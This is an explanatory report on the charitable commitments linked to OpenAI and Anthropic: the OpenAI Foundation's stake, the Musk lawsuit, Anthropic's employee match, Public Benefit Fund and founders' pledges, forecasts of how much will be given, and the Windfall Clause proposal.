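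But the charity may not keep what it owns. The nonprofit also owned the old right to profits above the caps, and its board agreed to exchange that right. OpenAI says the directors approved the new terms unanimously and had independent financial advisers.

The board also decides when to sell shares and how much to give away. California required OpenAI to give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to certain actions, such as a change of control of the company or a weakening of the foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. The two sides can take disputes over the agreement to a San Francisco court. None of the agreement's 28 numbered paragraphs sets a minimum payout or a timetable for selling shares, and the notice requirement doesn't cover ordinary share sales.

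California did require the board to carry out the nonprofit's charitable purpose. An attorney general could perhaps use this requirement against a foundation that gave away almost nothing for decades. But the case would be hard to argue, because the purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, and Taylor wrote that both the business and the foundation would advance that purpose. The directors could reply that overseeing OpenAI is itself charitable work.

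The foundation's directors also have a conflict of interest, because all but one of them sat on the company's board when the restructuring closed. Selling a large block of shares could help grantees who need the money, but it could also lower the share price and hurt the company's other shareholders. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked the *Chronicle* whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is one director among several, so the phrase overstates his legal control, but it is fair to ask who will push for faster giving.

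The foundation could sell some of its ordinary shares and stay in control, because its right to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock. It would lose some influence, since other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain expressed more concern about the warrant, which rewards the foundation if the company grows rapidly and might make it less willing to slow down for safety.

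Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, made a separate promise about their own money when they signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. There is no reliable public total for their giving, so outsiders can't calculate their fulfillment ratio. The OpenAI Foundation's grants don't count toward their pledge because that money never belonged to them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, for abandoning their commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He argued that their communications with him during its founding had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the assets for a particular charitable purpose. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

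OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had carried no conditions and that the company needed the restructuring to compete, The Decoder (2026) reported. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

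Musk said he would appeal. He may have difficulty, because appeals courts usually defer to juries on questions of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this finding.

The case did not settle whether a court can enforce the promises that OpenAI's founders made. It does show that a donor to a particular charity can get much further in court than anyone trying to enforce the Giving Pledge could. Musk could point to a recipient, a stated purpose and money he had already given, and his claims reached a jury.

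The time limit on suing makes it harder to enforce a promise that an organization changes gradually. Goldman reported that Musk had three years to sue. He filed in August 2024, so his claims were too late if the three years had started before August 2021. At that time the nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, ChatGPT did not exist, and the profit caps would last four more years. A donor who sued then would have had to persuade a court that the founders had broken their promise even though much of the original structure was still in place.

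Musk's case was also a poor test of the profit cap. The right to the excess profits belonged to the nonprofit, so its directors and the attorneys general were the natural people to defend it. But the directors had voted for the exchange, and the attorneys general had agreed not to object.

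## Anthropic's three giving commitments

A charity owns a large part of OpenAI. Anthropic has no such owner, so how much wealth it gives away will depend on promises by the company and the people who work there. Employees have pledged some of their own shares, and the company adds more. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stakes.

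Anthropic (2026) priced its first public shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports *TechCrunch*'s estimates that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. The table converts those estimates to the listing price. The percentages assume about 16.9 billion shares in total, the figure that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, derived from the company's filing.

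| Commitment | Shares (million) | Share of the company | Value at $83 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges | 242 | 1.4% | 20 |
| Company match | 558 | 3.3% | 46 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% | 70 |
| Founders' pledges | 1,348 | 8.0% | 112 |
| Total | 2,995 | 17.7% | About 249 |

Anthropic's own total is slightly higher. In October it said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Employees may have pledged more than *TechCrunch* estimated, or Anthropic may be including other people's pledges. Either way, the founders' pledges are the largest part of the total and the easiest to cancel.

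The total dollar value changes by about $3 billion for every $1 change in the share price, which fell from $97.17 at the end of the first day to $87.64 two trading days later.

### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the match. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares, charity receives 40,000, worth $3.3 million at the listing price.

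*TechCrunch*'s two estimates are consistent if longer-serving employees made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. Matching $15 billion at three to one adds $45 billion, and matching the other $8 billion at one to one brings the total match to $53 billion. Anthropic has 5,300 employees (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so the average participant has pledged almost $9 million at $95 a share. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because early employees tend to own far more stock than recent ones.

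The company makes its matching donations in Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the public, says that these shares normally carry no votes. They generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore get the normal market price when it sells, and until then the match doesn't weaken anyone's control of the company.

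Shareholders bear the cost of the match, since each ends up owning a smaller part of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for charitable giving. American companies normally record a donation as an expense when they make it or promise it unconditionally. If the expense was for the match, Anthropic had probably made or unconditionally promised at least part of its contribution before the listing.

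Employees can't take back shares they have already moved into a donor-advised fund (DAF) or given to another charity, but they still own any shares they have only pledged. The $23 billion is an estimate of what employees have pledged, and Canelakes doesn't say how much of it they have already transferred.

Even those pledges may be more binding than the Giving Pledge. An employee promises a specific number of shares, and the company agrees in return to give shares of its own. A court could treat the match as consideration, as Cardozo did with Allegheny College's duty to name a fund after its donor. An employee who gave away shares because Anthropic had promised to match them would also have a good argument that the company must do so. Both arguments depend on the plan's terms, which could make the promises revocable.

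Most of the money can't move yet. Most shareholders face a lockup of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027, though first-quarter results could end it sooner. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until spring. They did have an earlier chance to raise cash. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

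After the lockup, working charities may still have to wait, because DAFs have no payout rule. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that he expects this younger generation of donors to give more quickly. Nash may know these donors well, since Anthropic works with Daffy, but he has a business interest in persuading people that DAFs don't just hold money. Outsiders may never be able to check whether he is right, because DAF providers don't have to name the donors behind their accounts.

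### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund in October, subject to approval by stockholders. The filing shows the company contributed 846.8 million shares to it. The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns. The company said it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund could address was instability for workers as AI changes the labor market.

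Anthropic has not yet given these shares away in the usual sense, because it owns the LLC that holds them and nobody outside the company has received anything. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan are in a similar position with the shares they hold through their own LLC. Accountants normally treat a company's shares as not outstanding while its own subsidiary holds them, so other shareholders give up nothing until the fund passes the shares, or money from selling them, to someone else.

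The owner of an LLC can normally change its rules or close it, so Anthropic's board could probably reverse the commitment unless the fund's governing documents let an outsider stop it. A veto for an independent trustee, for example, would make the commitment much stronger. The company has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

The public has little legal protection in the meantime. State attorneys general can go to court to protect the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but no official has a similar role for an ordinary company's subsidiary. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. Delaware law allows stockholders, but not charities or displaced workers, to sue if directors neglect that duty.

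The same problem affects Anthropic's promise not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The tax code limits lobbying by charities and bans them from supporting candidates. Those rules don't cover the fund because it is not a charity, so the public has to rely on the company's word.

The fund still seems more secure than the founders' pledges. The company has put a specific number of shares into it and told investors about them, so it would be difficult to cancel quietly. The founders would also gain much less from cancelling the fund than from breaking their own pledges. Each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so returning $70 billion to shareholders would be worth about $1 billion to each of them, compared with the about $16 billion each would keep by abandoning the personal pledge.

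Financial pressure could change this, as it did at OpenAI, which dropped its profit cap when it needed investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. The listing raised about $79 billion more for the company, but Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic ran short, it could issue new shares without drawing on the fund, though shareholders might then object to giving away another 5%.

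The fund could also become much larger, because the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *TechCrunch* reported that the baseline is the listing price, in which case the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share.

The announcement leaves it unclear how later steps would work. If each step is 50% above the last, the share price would have to reach about $187 for the second addition and $280 for the third. If each step is half of the original price, they would come at $166 and $207.50. The difference becomes very large if the company grows a lot:

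| Share price compared with the listing | Fund's maximum share if each step is 50% above the last | Fund's maximum share if each step is half the listing price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

These are upper limits under either reading, because the board decides whether to make each addition. So the promise to share more if Anthropic becomes enormously valuable is weaker than the promise of the first 5%.

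The fund has no timetable for distributing money, and there are no reports that it has paid anything out. If it were a private foundation, it would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year. Google's 2004 promise of 1% "in some form" had a similar weakness, since the company controlled most of the money and decided what counted. Anthropic has promised a larger share and has already set the stock aside, but it has not yet said how outsiders can track the spending.

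### The founders' pledge

The pledge covers Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, along with Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Benjamin Mann has also been at Anthropic from the start, but the filing's references to the co-founders don't include him.

Each of the seven founders held between 232 million and 244 million shares in September 2026, including some options and stock awards. If they give away 80%, each would keep about $4 billion worth at the listing price.

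According to the filing, the founders have pledged 80% of their "personal equity", which is easier to measure than the Giving Pledge's "majority of their wealth". Anyone who knows how many shares a founder had can count how many they have given away, and a rising share price doesn't make early gifts look smaller. The value of the pledges also rises with the value of the company. In March, *Transformer* estimated that the founders' pledges were worth $37.8 billion, and by the listing they were worth three times as much.

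But the word "personal" is open to interpretation. The filing includes shares that founders own through trusts, and the $112 billion estimate counts them. If a trust holds shares for a founder's family, the founder might not consider them personal equity. This can matter a lot. Trusts for David Rockefeller's children, for example, held most of his fortune.

Each founder can cancel the pledge alone. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open.

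Dario Amodei has already irrevocably transferred 4.6 million shares to DAFs. The filing lists them under his name, but Lichtenberg explains that Amodei no longer owns them, though he still votes them under proxy agreements. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price. If they count toward his pledge, he has given away about 2% of the shares listed under his name and would have to give another 192 million shares to reach 80%. The filing doesn't show whether working charities have received any of that money.

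The other founders may have made gifts that don't appear in the table of holdings, which lists only shares they own or have some power over. Future gifts should be easier to follow, because American law requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days. That rule will cover Dario and Daniela Amodei, though perhaps not all of the other founders.

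The lockup is a good reason for the founders not to have given more yet. It lasts up to 365 days from November 18, 2026, though it could end earlier with the third-quarter results for 2027. Some of their shares may become available after about 180 days, so large gifts are unlikely before May 2027. Most of the stock could remain locked until November 2027.

The founders also can't have sold much of their stock at the listing. All seven appeared in the October filing as possible sellers, but existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering. Even if the founders sold all of those, that would be only 1.4% of their combined holdings.

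The lockup doesn't explain why the founders gave so little before the listing, since private shares can also go to charity. Pollard reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The founders could probably have done something similar with part of their shares, although they may have had tax reasons to wait or wanted more time to choose recipients.

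### Keeping control after giving shares away

At many companies, a founder who gives away shares also gives away votes, which is a reason to delay. Anthropic's founders can give away shares without losing their majority, because they jointly own an LLC whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

That share has no economic value, but the founders keep its votes no matter how many ordinary shares other people own. Sataua explains that each founder remains a member of the LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, or 4.8 million for someone who held 240 million. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still help decide how the LLC votes. Keeping the 80% pledge would leave them with ten times as many shares as they need to remain a member.

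The founders do not have full control of Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders would still largely run Anthropic and could overrule the trust with the employees' support. He also noted that the trust would take over once enough founders had left.

These rules make the pledge easier to keep, because the founders could give away most of their wealth and still have much of their power over the company.

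### Amodei's reasons and the critics' doubts

Dario Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI. He argued that people who get rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." By that reasoning, the money should reach other people while AI is changing the economy, but the pledge has no deadline.

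Amodei was interested in charity before he was rich. Kaplan recalled that the two of them talked on a drive as doctoral students about which causes could do the most good. Amodei and Clark have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge. This history makes it less likely that the 80% pledge is just publicity for the listing, but many people later change plans they made sincerely.

The philosopher Émile Torres raised that possibility when *Transformer* asked about giving by people at Anthropic. Torres said that effective altruists, whose movement has close ties to the company, have long worried about "value drift", and that it has already happened to some of their leaders. David Callahan, the founder of *Inside Philanthropy*, said very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy and don't know how to spend so much money well.

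Callahan still expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promise eventually, asking, "what else are you going to do with all the money?" That is a weak argument, since people can keep the money. According to Peter Thiel, Elon Musk asked a similar question, and Musk has given away about 1% of his fortune.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher who has strongly criticized effective altruism, thought Anthropic's employees would mostly honor their pledges because they seem "very smart and morally motivated". His prediction is more persuasive coming from a critic, but it is based only on his impression of their character.

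Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought AI donors might give sooner because they believe the technology brings extreme danger and great promise.

DeVaan, who co-wrote *Gilded Giving 2026*, has a more basic objection. In a Fortune (2026) article about Anthropic's earlier donations, she said that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that the public should decide what AI companies owe. Her objection would apply even if the founders gave away everything they promised, because they would still choose the recipients.

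Finding suitable recipients could also slow the giving. Employees who care about AI safety may want to support groups that evaluate AI companies, but some of those groups have to stay independent of Anthropic. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Transformer* that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Other causes, such as global health, don't have this conflict and could use much more money. GiveDirectly has been preparing for larger donations by securing a supply of mobile phones, which poor households need to receive its cash transfers.

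### Gifts announced around the listing

In November Anthropic promised to put $50 million into a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation to support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. A food bank, a homeless shelter, the anti-poverty charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy program shared the first $500,000. A company spokesperson said this money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

The company had already made two larger promises in 2026, committing $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI. Claude Corps may help the nonprofits, but it could also bring Anthropic new customers. With the San Francisco pledge, these commitments total $400 million, or about 0.6% of the fund's value at the listing price. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First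 Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts that as policy spending rather than charity.

The day after the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that at least one Anthropic founder would donate to Trump Accounts, which Musk has also promised to support. The gift was due within weeks, while most of the founders' shares were locked up, so it will probably have to come from cash or the few shares they could transfer.

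## What the record predicts for AI developers

Most of the Anthropic founders' shares are still in a lockup, so it is too early to judge their pledge by their own giving. Forecasters handle such cases with reference-class forecasting. They start from how a group of similar promises turned out and adjust for known differences. This keeps them from relying too much on how sincere someone seems. Choosing the group is the hard part, because different groups lead to very different forecasts.

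### Which promises are similar?

Living signatories of the Giving Pledge made the promise most similar to the AI developers' promises, since both are public, revocable and open-ended. After 15 years, the original signatories who are still billionaires have a fulfillment ratio of 16 to 18%. Their final record may be much better, because they could still give the rest through their wills.

Signatories who have died gave away 43% of their wealth on average, and 8 of 22 gave at least half. But they had about $2 billion each, a tenth of what each Anthropic founder has.

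Pledges with a stated sum or deadline have had mixed results. Jeff Bezos's climate fund has paid out 24% of the promised money after almost seven years, while the organizations collecting donations for Notre-Dame received 83% of what donors had promised in less than six years.

Completed transfers have the best record, because a donor can't take back a finished gift. They are a misleading guide to whether people who have only promised will give, because they leave out everyone who never made the transfer. They are the right comparison for the OpenAI Foundation, which already owns its shares, though it's still unclear how quickly it will spend the money.

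### The founders' $112 billion

The seven founders' shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price, and 80% of that is $112 billion. If the share price never changed, what the founders gave and what they kept would always total $140 billion. If they matched the living signatories' 16 to 18%, they would have given $22 billion to $25 billion after 15 years.

That may be too low, because the founders promised 80% and the signatories only half. The signatories have given 32 to 36% of what they promised. The same share of $112 billion is $36 billion to $40 billion.

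There is also a mismatch in using the signatories' ratio here. It is low largely because their fortunes grew, whereas this example assumes no growth. Their yearly rate of giving avoids this problem. They gave roughly 2.3% of their wealth a year, and at that rate the founders would give away 29% of their shares in 15 years:

1 − e^(−0.023 × 15) = 0.29

That comes to $41 billion. Because the founders promised a percentage of their shares, the 29% would be the same at any share price. At this rate they would need about 70 years to reach 80%. To reach 80% in 15 years, they would have to give away about 10.7% of their remaining shares every year.

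The table applies each record to the founders' pledge.

| Starting point | Record | Equivalent for the founders ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Living signatories, share of wealth | 16–18% after 15 years | 22–25 |
| Bezos's climate pledge | 24% after almost 7 years | 27 |
| Living signatories, share of the promised half | 32–36% after 15 years | 36–40 |
| Living signatories, yearly rate | 2.3% a year for 15 years | 41 |
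| Dead signatories, share of wealth | 43% | 60 |
| Notre-Dame pledges | 83% after less than 6 years | 93 |
| Dead signatories, share of the promised half | 86% | 96 |
| Full compliance | 100% | 112 |

The $96 billion figure is probably too high, because a few people who gave away nearly everything, such as Chuck Feeney, raise the average. If the founders kept their pledge as often as the dead signatories did, two or three of the seven would keep it in full.

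All of these figures are rough predictions. Every $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.3 billion. Fifteen years is an arbitrary period to use, because the promise has no deadline. Four fortunes largely determine the living signatories' ratio, and a few different decisions by Bill Gates or Mark Zuckerberg could have changed it greatly. The founders are only seven people at one company, so a single event could cause all of them to give more or less than expected.

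### What kept promises have in common

Irrevocable transfer matters most among the features that might separate kept promises from broken ones. Warren Buffett could stop giving to the Gates Foundation, but he couldn't take back the $48 billion it had already received. But a completed transfer doesn't guarantee that working charities get the money soon. The Musk Foundation, for example, has made grants to another Musk nonprofit.

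Bezos is behind schedule on his pledge, even though it has a deadline and is publicly tracked. But without tracking, nobody can tell whether a donor has kept a promise, as with Google's 1% pledge and most of the racial-equity pledges.

Donors seem more likely to keep a pledge when it names an independent recipient with bills to pay, as at Notre-Dame. A fund that the donor controls has less reason to press for the money.

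As a donor's wealth grows, a pledge to give away a share of it becomes harder to meet, while a pledge of a fixed sum becomes easier to afford. Even so, Bezos is behind on a fixed sum he can easily afford.

Donors who keep control can also change what the money is for, as Google did. By contrast, when California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, that were governed separately from the insurers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation has charitable assets, but its governance is not separate from OpenAI's.

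Several of these features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The table shows which features each AI commitment has.

| Commitment | Irrevocable? | Deadline | Named recipient | Public tracking | Effect of growth | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap, dropped in 2025 | No | None | The nonprofit | No, the terms were private | Larger share for the nonprofit | OpenAI's board |
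| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Yes | Already transferred | The foundation | Tax filings | Worth more | A board that overlaps with the company's |
| The foundation's $25 billion commitment | Only grants already paid | None | Broad fields only | Tax filings and announcements | Easier to afford | The same board |
| Sam Altman's Giving Pledge | Only completed gifts | Death | None | None | More to give | Altman |
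| Anthropic employees' pledges | Once transferred | None announced | Donor's choice | Very little | Same number of shares, worth more | The employee, then often as adviser to a DAF |
| Anthropic's match | Once transferred | None announced | Follows the employee's gift | Company accounts | Same number of shares, worth more | As above |
| Public Benefit Fund | No | None | None | Details promised | Board may add shares | Anthropic |
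| Anthropic founders' pledges | About 0.3% so far | None | None | Insider reports for some founders | Same number of shares, worth more | Each founder |

The 0.3% is Dario Amodei's transfer of 4.6 million of the roughly 1.35 billion shares the founders pledged. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation's stake, most of the money in these commitments is still revocable or has no spending deadline.

### Reasons to expect more giving

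The founders pledged before they had most of their wealth. When Amodei explained the pledge in January 2026, *Forbes* estimated that each founder had $3.7 billion (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). By the listing, each had about $20 billion. People may find it easier to give away money they have never thought of as their own.

But early promises don't always work that way. Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan signed the Giving Pledge when they had $4 billion, about as much as each Anthropic founder had in January. Fifteen years later, their fulfillment ratio was about 5%.

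Another Facebook co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, may be a better comparison. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard, or about $7 billion, according to the technology site TNW. In March, Transformer said the Anthropic founders' pledges, then worth $37.8 billion, were nearly four times Moskovitz's wealth, which implies he had about $10 billion. If nearly all of Coefficient's money came from the couple, they have given away a little over 40% of the total of their giving and remaining wealth, even without counting money in their foundation. The same ratio would mean about $60 billion from Anthropic's founders. But one couple is weak evidence, especially a couple already well known for giving, and Sam Bankman-Fried came from the same movement.

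AI donors also have an unusual reason to hurry. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich noted that many people at AI companies expect machines to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years. If they are right, there may be much less need for charity afterwards, so donations would do more good now. Donors may also want to fund efforts to prevent disasters before then. Amodei's reasoning supports giving soon, but people don't always act on their predictions.

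The company match gives employees a further incentive to keep their pledges. An employee who backs out gives up the chance to direct up to four times as much money as the original gift. Anthropic has announced no such incentive for the founders' pledges.

Publicity should also help a little. Amodei has criticized rich people who think philanthropy is "inevitably fraudulent or useless", as Fore reports, so he would look especially bad if he kept his shares. But Larry Ellison amended his pledge without any visible penalty.

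### Reasons to expect less giving

Growth on this scale is unusual even among technology companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, more than 350 times as much. The founders now have to find good uses for far more money than they once expected, and the temptation to keep it has grown too.

Charities would also struggle to sell so much stock quickly. The founders have pledged about 1.35 billion shares, while Canelakes reports that Anthropic's record listing involved 980 million shares. Selling all the pledged shares within a few months could lower the share price and the value of the gifts. This is a reason to spend the money gradually, but not to delay giving it, since a foundation can accept shares and sell them over several years.

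Owners often hold on to shares because they want to keep control of a company. This matters less for Anthropic's founders, who can keep their controlling vote without keeping most of their shares, than for the OpenAI Foundation, which would lose some influence by selling.

Competition for capital helped end OpenAI's profit cap. It threatens companies' promises more than individuals' promises, because an Anthropic founder who gives away personal shares doesn't take money from the company's budget.

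The public may also lose some of its power to make AI developers keep their promises. Amodei expects that AI will eventually "be able to do everything", according to Fore. Workers can put pressure on companies today by striking or quitting. If AI companies needed very few workers, they would feel much less of that pressure, possibly when their profits were highest. Voters, courts and tax authorities would still have power over them. No past pledge tests this argument, because donors have always made their fortunes in economies that needed workers.

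### A forecast for 2041

The signatories' yearly rate suggests that the founders will have given about $41 billion by late 2041, and Moskovitz's record suggests about $60 billion. On balance, the differences between the founders and the signatories seem to favor more giving than the signatories' record implies. The founders can keep control of the company without keeping their shares, they have stated reasons to hurry, and their 80% target is easy to check.

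A reasonable central guess is that they will have irrevocably given about half of what they pledged, or $55 billion at the listing price. Anything from $20 billion to the full $112 billion is plausible. This estimate is a judgment based on the comparisons. The total could change a lot if one or two founders gave everything or nothing.

Working charities would have received much less by then. If the founders gave the $55 billion evenly over 15 years to vehicles that paid out 9.2% of their assets a year, charities would have received about $25 billion by the end. At a payout rate of 20%, they would have received nearly $40 billion. Even if the founders transferred the whole $112 billion immediately to a foundation that paid out 5% a year, charities would have received only about $60 billion. All three figures assume that undistributed money earns no return.

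Employees will probably transfer a larger share of their pledged stock than the founders will, because of the match. Anthropic will more likely than not keep the Public Benefit Fund's original 5% for public purposes, but the record doesn't indicate how soon it will spend the money.

### What others expect

The most widely cited estimate of AI giving comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* by Nan Ransohoff (2026), who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. She added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledges, and the money from Anthropic employees and the company match, and got about $370 billion. She assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, annual spending would be closer to $100 billion.

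Her total has not changed since May, although its inputs have. Anthropic's listing raised the value of the founders' pledges to $112 billion and that of the employees' pledges and match to $66 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake has reportedly fallen from 26% to about 22.5%, which would be worth $191 billion at her valuation of OpenAI. The new total is $369 billion, excluding Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

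The 10% is harder to defend, because the founders still own almost everything they have pledged. Ransohoff called it conservative because foundations pay out 5 to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25%, but those rates apply to money donors have already given away. The last column of this table replaces the 10% with rates closer to what donors have done so far.

| Source of money | Ransohoff's estimate of assets ($ billion) | Yearly spending at 10% ($ billion) | Yearly giving at observed rates ($ billion) |
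|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic founders | 90 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic employees and match | 60 | 6 | 6–12 |
| Total | 370 | 37 | 10–16 |

For the OpenAI Foundation, the last column uses the $1 billion in grants it reportedly approved over eight months. For the founders, it uses the signatories' rate of 2.3% of total wealth. For employees, it assumes that DAFs hold all the money and pay out 10 to 20% a year. That assumption makes the total too high for the next few months, because many employees can't transfer most of their shares until spring. The total could be far too low in the long term, since the OpenAI Foundation has only begun. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its health grants, and new staff should help it spend faster.

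Ransohoff described the $37 billion as intended spending. She warned that the companies could do badly or donors could become more cautious, and that there were far too few strong organizations to use the money.

In the *Asterisk* discussion, Reich said rich people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of new wealth. He was particularly worried that wealth advisers would persuade Anthropic's employees to leave their money in DAFs. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, was less concerned because he believed DAFs paid out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that some accounts stay untouched for decades despite that average. Both could be right, since a few accounts that spend everything quickly can raise the average.

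Berger thought an annual rate of about 10% was "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. He also suspected that the OpenAI Foundation would eventually become a private foundation and have to follow the 5% rule, which would require it to give several times as much as it does now.

Berger later discussed a boom of $40 billion a year in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. TNW pointed out that this was essentially Ransohoff's estimate, repeated by the head of the organization likely to benefit most from it. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) gives a figure of $50 billion to $100 billion a year within the next few years. Even $50 billion a year would require faster spending or higher valuations than Ransohoff assumed in her main estimate.

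McIntire, in *Always be closing*, objected that nobody could verify the private valuations behind Ransohoff's total. Since November this objection has applied only to OpenAI, because Anthropic now has a market price. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* called the estimates speculative and questioned whether founders and employees would honor pledges they made before a listing. Chuzeville's (2026) model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* reduces the $370 billion in stages to account for shares that donors can't yet sell, slow payouts, and money that goes to other causes.

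Donors may be slow to give even if they feel the urgency that the historian Benjamin Soskis expects. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending such money is hard and "not an automatic step".

Some funders have already acted on the optimistic forecasts. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to become available for such work. The larger commitment is stronger evidence of what its staff believe than a quotation would be, but they could still be wrong. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on wild animal welfare, said effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one donor.

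### The case for binding promises in advance

OpenAI kept its profit cap only until the cap became inconvenient. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at the University of Oxford, had already proposed preventing this by having AI companies sign binding promises before they had much to lose. Each company would sign a contract to donate part of any extremely large future profits. It would owe nothing until its yearly profits exceeded 0.1% of the world's economic output, and then a rising percentage of each additional dollar.

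The main argument is that such a promise is cheap when the profits are unlikely. In the paper's example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion a year. If the company had only a 1% chance of earning that much, the promise's expected cost in 2019 would be about $650 million, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, or only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Once the company is earning trillions, it has a much stronger reason to refuse.

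An AI developer also has a stronger reason to break the promise. In *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, published by Cullen O'Keefe (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its obligation. Lawyers with a budget of perhaps $10 million would have to write a contract that could withstand that effort.

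O'Keefe was not fully convinced. He suggested naming a few recipients, who would have a strong interest in suing, and making the company pay their legal costs. Another reader replied that spending more on lawyers eventually stops helping. These points make the problem smaller, but the company could still have far more money than anyone trying to enforce the contract.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, raised a narrower objection based on English law. A company might save money by breaking the contract and paying damages if it expected a court to award less than the company owed. Courts can sometimes order a company to do what it promised, but not if the recipient gave nothing in return. The essay recommended promising a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something unique than the payment of money.

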